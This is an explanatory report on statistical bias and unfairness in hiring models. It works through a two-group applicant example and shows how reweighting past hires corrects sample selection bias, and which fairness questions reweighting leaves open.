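# Statistical bias and unfairness in hiring models: what reweighting the training data can and cannot settle

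## Two meanings of "biased", and the hiring example used throughout

Many employers use statistical models to help decide whom to hire. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into sourcing (gathering candidates), screening (cutting a large pool down to a number that people can look at properly), selection (interviews and offers) and the evaluation of employees after they start. A screening model scores each applicant, and the employer passes over those with low scores.

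Critics who call hiring models biased usually mean that the models treat some people unfairly. Statisticians use the word in an older, technical sense, for estimates that are consistently too high or too low. A model can be biased in either sense, or both. Statisticians have well-tested methods for correcting statistical bias, but a model corrected this way can still be unfair.

### Training a screening model

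A hiring model is trained on records of people whose results the employer already knows. Each record holds *features*, facts available when the person applied (a degree, years of experience, answers to a questionnaire), and a *label*, the outcome to predict. Someone has to choose the label, such as a manager's rating or how long the employee stayed, because no personnel file has an entry for "good employee". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that a firm that uses performance reviews as the label takes on whatever biases its managers had.

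X stands for the features and Y for the label, which is 1 if managers rated the person good and 0 if they did not. The model is a function s(X) that turns features into a *score* between 0 and 1. A *loss function* measures how bad each error is, and a common choice is the squared error, (s(X) − Y)². The computer then adjusts the function to make the average loss over all the records as small as it can.

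Suppose that 100 past employees had identical features and that managers rated 80 of them good. The model has to give all 100 the same score s, so the total loss is 80(1 − s)² + 20s², which is smallest at s = 0.8, the share of employees with those features who were rated good. This score estimates the probability that a new applicant with the same features will do well. Every record counts equally unless the analyst gives some more weight, so a group with few records has little effect on the result.

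A *cut-off* turns scores into decisions by sending forward only the applicants who score above it. Training does not determine where the cut-off should be. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) sets out a simple model of hiring in which the employer takes everyone whose expected contribution to profits exceeds the wage, which amounts to a cut-off at the wage.

### Statistical bias and sample selection bias

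*Statistical bias* is a systematic gap between what a method estimates and the true quantity. If θ is the truth and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is the average of θ̂ over many repetitions, minus θ. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a retailer whose estimated delivery times are consistently a few hours too early; one late parcel would not be enough to show bias. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses "estimator bias" more loosely, for the gap in a single sample, such as an average height of 210 cm among the people measured when the population's average is 170 cm. Even a properly random sample nearly always has some gap, so in the stricter sense a method is biased only if the gap remains when its estimates are averaged over many samples.

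Bias in this sense also differs from inaccuracy. The University of Illinois course text *Algorithmic Bias* compares two weather forecasters. One predicts the average temperature every day. These forecasts are often badly wrong, but they are unbiased because they are too high as often as they are too low. The other forecaster is always within 3°F of the actual temperature and never too low, so those forecasts are accurate but biased.

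*Sample selection bias* is statistical bias that arises because the training records are not a random sample of the population of interest. Stinson gives the example of a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a bulletin board, where tall people are more likely to reach it. Recruiting more volunteers from the same sheet will not remove the bias, since they will also tend to be tall.

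Hiring data almost inevitably have this problem, because an employer learns how well people do the job only by employing them. How much harm it does depends on what information past recruiters used. Kasy's analysis shows that if the model has every feature used in past decisions, the people hired with given features are a sound guide to everyone with those features, as long as the firm hired some of them. The data can mislead when recruiters also used something that nobody recorded. Suppose a recruiter hired a few applicants with thin résumés because they had impressed at interview, and they did well. A model that has only the résumés will treat thin résumés as a good sign.

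### Accurate and unfair, inaccurate and harmless

Unfairness has no definition that everyone accepts. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan deny that any single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for it. A workable starting point is the definition Stinson takes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on bias in computer systems, under which a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This definition does not involve estimates, and it is easy to find cases of statistical bias without unfairness, or the reverse.

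Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees with the highest predicted contribution to profits. Two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, lose out to white colleagues. An audit finds that this happened because, based on historical data, Lakisha was more likely than her colleagues to have children and Jamal was more likely to be caring for older relatives, either of which might leave less time for work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profits as intended. Even if all the predictions were correct, many people would still think Lakisha and Jamal had a complaint, and better data would not resolve it.

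A model can also be right on average but wrong about one group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit while refusing loans to creditworthy minority applicants. Unlike in Lakisha's case, the lender's model makes mistakes about the people it turns down, and the high overall profit hides them.

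Stinson's own example is the British school-leaving grades of 2020. After the pandemic led to exams being cancelled, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had proposed, using each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the model could not predict one for any current pupil. Grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods, and some pupils dropped from A* to C and lost university places. Stinson points out that the data covered every school's exam history, so a skewed sample was not the cause. That seems right, but the model was still statistically biased in one respect, because its predictions for brilliant pupils at weak schools were bound to be too low. The case is best treated as unfairness without *sample selection* bias.

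The retailer with the early delivery estimates, by contrast, has a statistical bias but wrongs no group if every customer waits the same extra hours. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare this with Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many American cities, the service reached the neighbourhoods of a share of white residents more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon answered that it had gone by cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Its cost estimates may have been good, but people objected to the pattern of who got the service, given the country's history of segregation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit.

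### Statistical, moral and legal standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, propose that bias is deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from the true population value. A judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm, and legally biased if it deviates from a legal one. The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures they use, women held 7.8% of aerospace engineering jobs and 97% of speech and language pathology jobs. Both numbers are far from the share of women in the population, but whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution ought to be, which employment surveys can't measure.

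Even statistical bias depends on which population the model is meant to describe. A self-driving model trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased for driving in Pittsburgh but biased for driving in the United States as a whole. Similarly, a hiring model trained on past employees may accurately describe people like those the firm used to hire, but the firm needs it to judge everyone who applies.

The standards can also conflict. Danks and London describe an algorithm for allocating healthcare whose decisions will shape the future population. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its designers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. In their harder employment example, gender has no moral relevance to job performance but correlates with a trait that does matter, that nobody would object to using,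 and that nobody can measure. Danks and London decline to say whether the model may use gender as a proxy, since ignoring it loses information but using it means judging people by a category that ought not to count. They also concede that people disagree about the moral standard itself, so on some questions any design will look biased to somebody. Under their scheme, anyone who calls a model biased has to name the standard it violates, but the scheme does not settle which standard should take priority.

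The two meanings are worth keeping apart because writers on the subject often confuse them. Kasy complains of "conceptual slippages" in the research literature between statistical notions of bias and error, economic notions of profit, and normative notions of fairness. "Unbiased" can mean that predictions are correct on average for people with given features. It can also mean that no unjustified inequality exists between groups. An author who shows the first may write as though the second followed. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, also object to the assumption that an unbiased model is inherently fair.

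The economist in the promotion story appears to make this mistake. However, the tradition that goes back to Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) defines discrimination as a departure from profit maximisation, and an economist who accepts that definition may be taking a considered position about which inequalities need justifying. Kasy rejects this position and would judge algorithms by their effects on people's welfare. The dispute is about values, and the accuracy of the company's predictions has no bearing on it.

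### The LeCun–Gebru dispute

The best-known dispute over these meanings began in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a tool that generates a sharp face from a pixelated one, and it turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". LeCun said that the tool had been trained mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) also quotes a conference talk from the same month, in which Gebru complained that people had recognized the need for more diverse data sets but stopped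 there, ignoring "social and structural problems".

LeCun's position shifted, or at least became clearer, over the tweets collected in Kurenkov (2020), *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*. He denied having said that data were the *only* cause of bias, and also listed the features, the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he maintained that in modern systems that learn their own features, data were the main remaining source, and that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training. Other researchers answered that this too was a choice about the algorithm, and that the choice of loss function would affect the faces the model produced even if the data covered the whole American population. Much of the rest of the discussion concerned tone and who should listen to whom. LeCun left Twitter after about a week.

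LeCun had a good case on the narrow question of why PULSE's image of Obama came out white. Gebru's claim was about what remains wrong after somebody has fixed the data, and PULSE is a poor test of that claim because it did not allocate anything people needed. Stinson gives a better test from 2020, when Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. There was no training set to correct, and Stinson observes that the boards could have "fixed the data" only by changing the children's surnames.

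### Two groups of a thousand applicants

The Toronto case involves no prediction, so it cannot show what happens when someone corrects a model's skewed data. This report therefore uses an invented firm that receives applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Every résumé is either strong or weak. In both groups, managers would rate 80% of the people with strong résumés as good at the job, and 20% of those with weak ones. Group A has 500 strong résumés and group B has 250. The example doesn't specify why, but the difference might come from schooling or from how earlier employers treated people in B.

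The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here being good at the job. For A it is (400 + 100) / 1,000, or 50%. For B it is (200 + 150) / 1,000, or 35%.

In the past, the firm hired 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones from A, but only 40% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones from B. An applicant from B was half as likely to be hired as an applicant from A with an equally good résumé. Suppose also that, within each group and résumé type, the firm's choices were unrelated to who would turn out well. The 80% and 20% rates of turning out well then also hold among those it hired.

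| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 250 | 750 | 2,000 |
| Would be rated good | 400 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 850 |
| Hired in the past | 400 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 675 |
| Hired and rated good | 320 | 20 | 80 | 15 | 435 |

(The matching figures for A in the second and third rows are a coincidence. They count different people.)

The firm has labels only for the 675 people it hired. Group A made up half of the applicants but makes up 74% of these records. If the firm used these records to estimate the share of its applicants who could do the job well, it would get 435 out of 675, or about 64%. The true figure is 850 out of 2,000, or 42.5%. This gap of about 22 percentage points is statistical bias, caused entirely by sample selection.

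Suppose a statistician corrects the record perfectly, so that it represents all 2,000 applicants, and trains a model on it. A strong résumé scores 0.8 and a weak one 0.2, whichever group it comes from, and both scores are exactly right. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model puts forward every applicant with a strong résumé, so the old preference for applicants from A over equally strong applicants from B is gone. The model still puts forward 500 people from A and 250 from B, which leaves open whether it is fair.

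## Reweighting the records of past hires to represent all applicants

The firm's 675 records over-represent the kinds of applicants it tended to hire. A statistician can correct this with *importance weights*, which set how much each record counts in training. If the firm hired one in ten applicants of some kind, each of those hires counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for similar applicants the firm rejected.

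The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the *target population*, the people for whom the model's results should hold. In the example this is all 2,000 applicants, though an employer could choose a different population.
2. Estimate the probability that the firm would hire each kind of applicant. This takes the features of everyone who applied, so the firm must have kept the applications it rejected. It does not take any performance ratings.
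3. Give each hire a weight equal to the overall hiring rate divided by that person's estimated hiring probability.
4. Train the model on the hires, multiplying each person's loss by their weight before adding up the losses.

### Why the weights work

The firm wants the model with the lowest average loss over all applicants, but it can only calculate averages over the people it hired. Bayes' rule links the two. For any set of features x, the share of hires who have those features is

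P(x | hired) = P(hired | x) × P(x) / P(hired).

Rearranging this gives

P(x) = w(x) × P(x | hired), where w(x) = P(hired) / P(hired | x).

Multiplying by w(x) therefore turns the mix of features among hires into the mix among applicants. Suppose also that people with the same features turn out well equally often whether or not the firm hired them, so that P(y | x) = P(y | x, hired). Writing ℓ for the loss and E for an average, we get

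E[ℓ(s(X), Y)] = Σ ℓ(s(x), y) × P(y | x) × P(x)
= Σ w(x) × ℓ(s(x), y) × P(y | x, hired) × P(x | hired)
= E[w(X) × ℓ(s(X), Y) | hired].

The left-hand side is the average loss among applicants, which the firm cannot observe. The last line rewrites it as a weighted average over hires, which the firm can calculate. Many analysts leave out P(hired) and use 1 / P(hired | x) as the weight. Because P(hired) is the same for everyone, this multiplies the total loss by a constant and does not change which model has the lowest loss.

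The derivation needs two assumptions. The first is that selection depended only on recorded features. This fails in the earlier case of the thin résumés, where the recruiter also relied on unrecorded interviews. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. If the firm never hired anyone without a degree, P(hired | x) is zero for those applicants, and there are no records of such hires to reweight.

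### The weights in the hiring example

The invented firm meets both assumptions, so the weights are easy to work out.

| | A, strong | A, weak | B, strong | B, weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 400 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 675 |
| Hiring probability | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% | |
| Weight (1 / probability) | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | |
| Hired, weighted | 500 | 500 | 250 | 750 | 2,000 |
| Hired and rated good | 320 | 20 | 80 | 15 | 435 |
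| Hired and rated good, weighted | 400 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 850 |

The weights make the 675 hires represent all 2,000 applicants, with the right number of each kind. Managers rated 340 of the 500 hires from group A as good, or 68%. After weighting, the figure is 500 out of 1,000, which is A's true base rate of 50%. For B, the rate falls from 95 out of 175, or 54%, to the true 35%. The uncorrected rates were too high in both groups because the firm mostly hired people with strong résumés. The correction slightly widens the gap between the groups, from about 14 percentage points to 15.

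The model of hiring probabilities has to include group, even if the screening model does not, because the firm's past recruiters treated the two groups differently. Suppose an analyst ignored group and used only the résumé. The firm hired 500 of the 750 applicants with strong résumés and 175 of the 1,250 with weak ones, so the weights would be 1.5 and about 7.1. The overall share of good workers would still be 42.5%, but the weighted records would represent about 1,314 people from A and 686 from B, and the base rates would be 47% for A and 33% for B. An analyst who checked only the overall share would not notice the mistake.

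### From survey sampling to machine learning

The idea comes from survey statistics, where organisers often give some people a higher chance of selection than others, for instance to get enough answers from a small region. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, weighted each unit in such a sample by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. They showed that estimates from unequal samples can be unbiased as long as the organisers know every chance of inclusion and none is zero. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) acknowledge in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that this insight may look simple now.

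Survey organisers know the chances of inclusion because they set them. Nobody designed an employer's records as a sample, so they are closer to the opt-in online surveys that de Waal and Scholtus discuss, where these chances are usually unknown, and the employer has to estimate them.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied weighting to fitting predictive models. Under *covariate shift*, as in the derivation above, the features have a different distribution in the training data than in the target population, but the relation between features and outcome is the same. Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, the best weight is the ratio of the two distributions if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation. If some setting does match, equal weights are best.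 For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between these two weightings.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, stated the identity for classifiers and for selection as a yes-or-no event, which is the form that suits hiring. Economists already had a correction of this kind from James Heckman's work in 1979, but it applied only to linear regression. Zadrozny distinguished four cases:

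- If selection has nothing to do with features or outcomes, there is no bias.
- If it depends only on the features, weighting removes the bias.
- If it depends only on the outcome, other corrections exist.
- If it depends on both, nobody can learn the true relation from the selected records alone, unless they also have the variables that explain the selection, for everyone, including the people not selected.

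Zadrozny argued for assuming the second case in practice because, even when it is not quite true, it is more realistic than the usual assumption that the sample is random. But it requires the analyst to include every variable that influenced selection, even those unrelated to the outcome.

To test the method, Zadrozny took data on charity donors and simulated a biased sample by keeping 30% of those with lower incomes and 90% of those with higher incomes. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. Over 1,000 repetitions, the uncorrected average was consistently too high, because richer people gave more. The weighted averages centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more between repetitions. This test used the true selection probabilities, which an employer would not have.

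### When weighting changes the predictions

In the hiring example, weighting changes the estimated base rates but not the model's scores. Without weights, 400 of the 500 hires with strong résumés were good, so the score is 0.8. With weights, 600 of 750 were good, so the score is still 0.8. Weak résumés score 0.2 either way (35 of 175 without weights, 250 of 1,250 with them).

This follows from Shimodaira's result about correctly specified models, because the screening model can assign any two scores to strong and weak résumés, including the true ones. Tian (2024) gives a short proof of the general result in a course lecture. For each set of features, the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. If a model can match them everywhere, doing so minimizes the expected loss for every kind of applicant at once, regardless of how many there are of each.

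A misspecified model cannot fit all applicants well, and the weights affect which ones it fits poorly. For example, a model that can only give everyone the same score would give 0.64 if trained on the unweighted records. With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm would send every applicant forward. Trained on the weighted records, the model would give everyone 0.425, and the firm would send nobody forward.

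In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues used a less extreme example from Shimodaira. They fitted a straight line to points scattered around the curve y = x³ − x, which falls in the middle and rises on both sides. The test points lay mostly in the middle, with a mean x of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The training points had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so many were on the rising part. The best straight line has a slope of +0.5 for the training distribution and about −0.73 for the test distribution. A hiring model with the same problem would prefer applicants with more of some quality when it should prefer those with less. In 100 trials, the line fitted without weights predicted the test points very poorly, and weighting brought it much closer to the best line for the test distribution.

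It can be hard to tell in advance whether a method needs weights. Zadrozny classed logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an outcome, as unaffected by selection on features when data are plentiful. This is true if the real probability follows such a curve, as it did in Zadrozny's artificial data, but not in general. Zadrozny also trained several methods on the Adult data set of census records, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the sample. For logistic regression, the harm from the biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another once the label is known, the error rate rose as the sample grew. Decision trees did very well, though Zadrozny had expected them to suffer.

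More flexible models can come closer to the true relation, so weighting tends to be less necessary for them. Most research on these models has assumed that they can match the relation exactly. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied what happens when they can't. They proved that for kernel ridge regression, a method that includes both simple and very flexible models, unweighted training gives the best approximation for the training population, while weighted training gives the best approximation for the target population. They also cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weights affected a neural network early in training, but not after it had separated the positive from the negative examples.

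Even when a model's scores are right, an employer needs weights to measure how well it works on all applicants. For this reason, Zadrozny argued that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training. With a cut-off of 0.5, the example's model rejects everyone with a weak résumé. This would exclude 35 of the 435 good workers among the 675 past hires (8%), but 250 of the 850 good workers among all applicants (29%).

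### Estimating the weights

The most direct way to estimate hiring probabilities, suggested by Zadrozny, is to train a second model on all the applicants, with "hired" or "not hired" as the label. This model must estimate the probabilities accurately, not just rank applicants in the correct order, because the weights are calculated from the probabilities themselves.

Small errors in the estimated probability of being hired change the weights most where that probability is low. If the second model estimated that the firm hired 75% of strong applicants from A when it actually hired 80%, their weight would be 1.33 instead of 1.25. If it also estimated 5% instead of 10% for weak applicants from B, their weight would double to 20, and 75 people would represent 1,500 instead of 750.

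Another option is to group similar applicants into clusters and use the share of each cluster that the firm hired. The worked example does this with four clusters. Real applicants have so many features that hardly any two are identical, so the analyst has to decide which differences to ignore.

An employer that has thrown away its rejected applications may still know how many applicants of each kind it had. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) showed that these totals are enough to compute the weights. The weight for each kind is its share of the target population divided by its share of the training data. Strong applicants from B made up 12.5% of applicants and 14.8% of hires, so their weight is 0.84. This equals the 2.5 in the table multiplied by the overall hiring rate of 33.75%. The paper's guarantee for the resulting model gets weaker as the rarest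 kind becomes rarer in the training data.

*Kernel mean matching*, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, skips the probabilities. It looks for weights that make the hires, on average, resemble the applicants. Matching the average of each feature would not be enough, because two groups can have the same average age and very different ages. The method therefore uses a mathematical function called a kernel to compare averages of a very large set of functions of the features, large enough that only identical distributions agree on all of them. If Φ(x) stands for this whole set, the computer picks weights βᵢ for m hires so as to minimise

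‖ (1/m) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ Φ(xⱼ′) ‖,

where the second sum runs over n people from the target population. The weights must average about 1, and none may exceed a set limit. Huang and colleagues reported that it improved on unweighted training in every one of their benchmark tests, and that it was the most accurate method in 13 out of 23.

Analysts can also make the weights less extreme after estimating them by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, as Kimura and Hino (2024) describe in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. A power of 0 makes all weights equal, and a power of 1 leaves them unchanged. With a power of one half, the largest weight in the hiring example would be about 2.8 times the smallest, instead of 8 times. This makes the results more stable but introduces some statistical bias.

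### How errors in the weights affect the model

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much worse a model gets when its weights are estimates instead of the true ones. Their answer covers a family of methods, including kernel ridge regression, in which a small change to the weights can only cause a small change in the model's errors. For weights based on clusters, they proved that the difference in expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

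(σ²κ²B² / 2λ) × √[(log 2m′ + log 1/δ) / (p₀n)].

Here B is the largest inverse hiring probability, true or estimated, and n is the number of applicants. p₀ is the share of applicants who are of the rarest kind, and m′ is the number of kinds among the hires. λ measures how strongly the training penalises complicated models, and σ and κ are constants that depend on the loss and the kernel.

The limit grows with the square of B, so it is four times as high if the firm hired one in twenty of its least favoured applicants instead of one in ten. It shrinks as p₀n, roughly the number of applicants of the rarest kind, grows, so ten thousand extra applications from common kinds of people would do little to lower it.

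In practice, limits like this are very loose. The proof relies on a similar limit for the estimated hiring probabilities. For the invented firm, which has four kinds of applicant and 250 people in the rarest, that limit allows errors of up to 0.14 at 95% confidence, which is more than the smallest probability, 0.10. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what makes weighting risky than for predicting the damage.

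Cortes and colleagues proved a similar limit for kernel mean matching. This limit grows in proportion to the largest weight rather than to its square, but it can be very high if many training records are nearly alike. With enough applicants, the limit for clusters is lower.

They also ran experiments on nine public data sets, none about hiring, from which they deliberately drew biased training samples. They measured error on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting the average. Weights from clusters reduced the error on all nine, from 0.903 to 0.635 on one set of simulated bank data but only from 0.395 to 0.375 on Californian house prices. Kernel mean matching reduced the error on five data sets and increased it on the other four, including the house prices, where it rose to 0.595.

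An employer should probably expect smaller gains than these. For each data set, Cortes and colleagues tried ten ways of biasing the sample and reported the one where the true weights helped most. Their results for kernel mean matching are less favourable than those of Huang and colleagues, who never saw it do worse than unweighted training. Cortes and colleagues also knew of no principled way to tune the method's settings on held-out data, because it produces weights only for the records it is given.

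### Amazon's simulation

The test of reweighting closest to real hiring is *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, by Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues in Amazon's Global Hiring Science group. They tried to estimate how well scores on a hiring test correlate with later performance among all candidates, when an employer sees performance only for the people it hired. Occupational psychologists have corrected for this gap since the 1940s with formulas that assume a straight-line relation and an even spread of performance around the line. The Case I formula assumes that hiring depended directly on performance, Case II on the test score, and Case V on something unmeasured.

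The group simulated three scenarios:

- In the *linear* scenario, the assumptions about the straight line and the even spread hold. In a sample data set, the correlation was 0.605 among hires and 0.622 among everyone else.
- In the *overfit* scenario, the test says nothing about a large cluster of poorly qualified candidates. They are 70% of candidates but a minority of hires, since the employer takes about 5% of them and half of the others. The correlation was 0.780 among hires but only 0.491 among all candidates.
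- In the *well-fit* scenario, the test works better than it appears to, because the people hired resemble each other more than candidates in general do. The correlation was 0.643 among hires and 0.709 among all candidates.

An employer that compared the last two tests using only its own staff would choose the one with 0.780, which is the worse test for judging candidates.

The simulation gave every candidate a true hiring probability, then added random noise to imitate an imperfect estimate. A candidate with a true probability of 10% would typically get an estimate between 4% and 23%. Bakhos and colleagues tested four versions of the weights. The plain version is P(hired) / P(hired | x). *Self-normalised* weights divide each weight by the average weight, so that they average exactly 1. *Truncated* weights cannot exceed the average weight times the square root of the number of hires. For the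 invented firm's 675 hires, that limit would be about 26 times the average, and no weight comes near it. The fourth version truncates the weights and then normalises them.

They generated 1,000 data sets of each size (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 candidates) for each scenario. The table gives the average difference between the corrected correlation and the true correlation among all candidates. Each cell has three numbers, one for each size in that order.

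| Correction | Well-fit | Overfit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.149, −0.145, −0.151 | 0.129, 0.130, 0.122 | −0.021, −0.020, −0.020 |
| Case I | 0.080, 0.089, 0.083 | 0.216, 0.225, 0.216 | 0.047, 0.014, 0.004 |
| Case II | −0.080, −0.076, −0.081 | 0.150, 0.151, 0.143 | −0.015, −0.015, −0.016 |
| Case V | 0.002, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.146 | 0.037, 0.014, 0.003 |
| Plain weights | −0.160, −0.157, −0.157 | −0.091, −0.103, −0.128 | −0.080, −0.096, −0.101 |
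| Self-normalised | 0.001, −0.002, 0.000 | 0.017, −0.007, −0.022 | −0.009, −0.007, −0.004 |
| Truncated | −0.055, −0.064, −0.098 | −0.002, −0.029, −0.075 | −0.098, −0.099, −0.101 |
| Truncated and self-normalised | −0.006, −0.001, 0.000 | 0.037, 0.009, −0.008 | −0.013, −0.008, −0.004 |

In the overfit scenario, all three traditional formulas did worse than no correction, and more data hardly helped. The formulas also sometimes required the square root of a negative number, and the table leaves out those failures.

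Plain weights also did badly, and were worse than no correction in the linear and well-fit scenarios. Bakhos and colleagues traced the problem to noise in the hiring probabilities. This is probably because errors in a probability do not cancel out in its inverse. An estimate that is half the true value doubles the weight, but one that is twice the true value only halves it, so noisy weights are too large on average. Self-normalising removes that excess and made by far the biggest difference. With 10,000 candidates or more, the truncated and self-normalised weights were never off by more than 0.009 on average. Bakhos and colleagues recommend this version for employers with large data sets.

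The simulation favoured weighting because its noisy estimates started from each candidate's true hiring probability, regardless of what determined it. In the linear scenario, that probability depended directly on how well the person would perform, which a model trained on résumés could not fully know. The results therefore show that normalised weights can work well when the estimated hiring probabilities are roughly right, but not that an employer could get such estimates from its own records.

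## Checking whether the reweighting worked

Training software will run with bad weights, so a reweighted model can be wrong without any error message. Inspecting the weights reveals some problems, but detecting others requires information from outside the hiring records.

### Effective sample size

Large weights make the results depend on a few people. In the example, each of the 75 hires from B with weak résumés stands for ten applicants. If three more of them had happened to turn out well, B's estimated base rate would have been 38% instead of 35%.

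The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this cost with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The firm's weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 11,250, so the effective sample size is 2,000² / 11,250, or about 356. This means the weighted average of the firm's 675 records is only as precise as an average of 356 equally weighted records, and its random error is about 38% larger than 675 equally weighted records would give. (The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally among all kinds of applicant, which is true here because outcomes with success rates of 80% and 20% have the same variance.) To compare the groups, an analyst should calculate the effective sample size for each one. It is 320 for A's 500 records and 123 for B's 175.

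The effective sample size can fall very fast. If the firm had hired only 5 of the 750 weak applicants from B, each of those 5 would have a weight of 150, and the firm's 605 records would provide only about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

The effective sample size can be high even when the weights are wrong. It reaches its maximum, 675, when every weight is 1, which is the same as not reweighting the data.

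### Applicants the firm never hired

Weighting also fails for any kind of applicant the firm never hired, a problem called lack of *overlap*. If the firm had hired nobody from B with a weak résumé, the effective sample size would look better than before, at 417 out of 600, because the largest weights would be gone.

If each weight is 1 divided by the hiring probability, the weights should add up to roughly the number of applicants, but here they would add up to 1,250 instead of 2,000. Self-normalising the weights, which worked well in Amazon's simulation, hides this shortfall, so the analyst should check the total before normalising. Comparing the weighted hires with the applicants one feature at a time would catch the earlier mistake of leaving group out of the hiring probabilities, which the total does not reveal.

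Real gaps are harder to spot because they usually involve combinations of features. A logistic regression extrapolates from other applicants, so it estimates a hiring probability above zero even for kinds of people the firm has never hired. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) checked for gaps when studying algorithms that pick applicants for interview. They plotted the estimated chance that human recruiters would have interviewed each person the algorithms chose, and found no cluster at or near zero. The absence of exact zeros means little, since their logistic model can't produce them, but the lack of a cluster near zero is reassuring.

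Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, propose a way to train when the hiring probabilities are uncertain. They let each probability lie anywhere within a margin of its estimate and search for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. They take the margin from the limit that Cortes and colleagues proved. For the invented firm's weak applicants from B, the range of possible probabilities would include zero, so these applicants' weight would have no upper limit. The method helps with moderate uncertainty, but it can't make up for applicants who are missing from the data.

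### Hiring based on unrecorded information

Rejected applicants have no ratings, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. As with the thin résumés, weighting does not solve it if interviewers were also influenced by things not recorded in any file.

Suppose that in each group, 40% of applicants with strong résumés interview very well. Of these, 95% would be good at the job, compared with 70% of the rest, so the overall rate is still 80%. Suppose also that the firm hires the people who interview very well before anyone else, and doesn't record how the interviews went.

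The firm hires 400 of the 500 strong applicants from A: the 200 who interviewed well and 200 of the rest. Of these, 330 (190 + 140) turn out to be good, or 82.5%. From B it hires only 100 of 250, all of whom interviewed well, and 95 are good. A model that uses group would therefore score a strong résumé at 0.825 for A and 0.95 for B, when both should be 0.80. Weighting doesn't correct this, because all 100 hires from B have the same weight. The effective sample size and the totals would be the same as before.

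One way to detect the problem is to compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters spot something useful that the files leave out, the people approved by strict recruiters should do better than people with the same features approved by lenient recruiters. The comparison is fair only if applicants are assigned to recruiters at random.

At the company that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency approved applicants 50% more often than one at the 25th, and leniency was unrelated to the applicants' recorded features. The people strict recruiters approved were no more likely to be hired after their interviews than those lenient recruiters approved, and if anything were slightly less likely. But these recruiters only read applications, so they had little unrecorded information to use. An employer whose records begin after face-to-face interviews should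 not expect the same result.

James Heckman's correction of 1979 tries to estimate the effect of unrecorded information and remove it. It has three steps:

1. Model the chance of being hired using all applicants, with a method called probit. This assumes that the firm hires someone when Zγ + u is above zero, where Z stands for recorded features, γ for their influence on hiring, and u for everything unrecorded, which follows a normal distribution.
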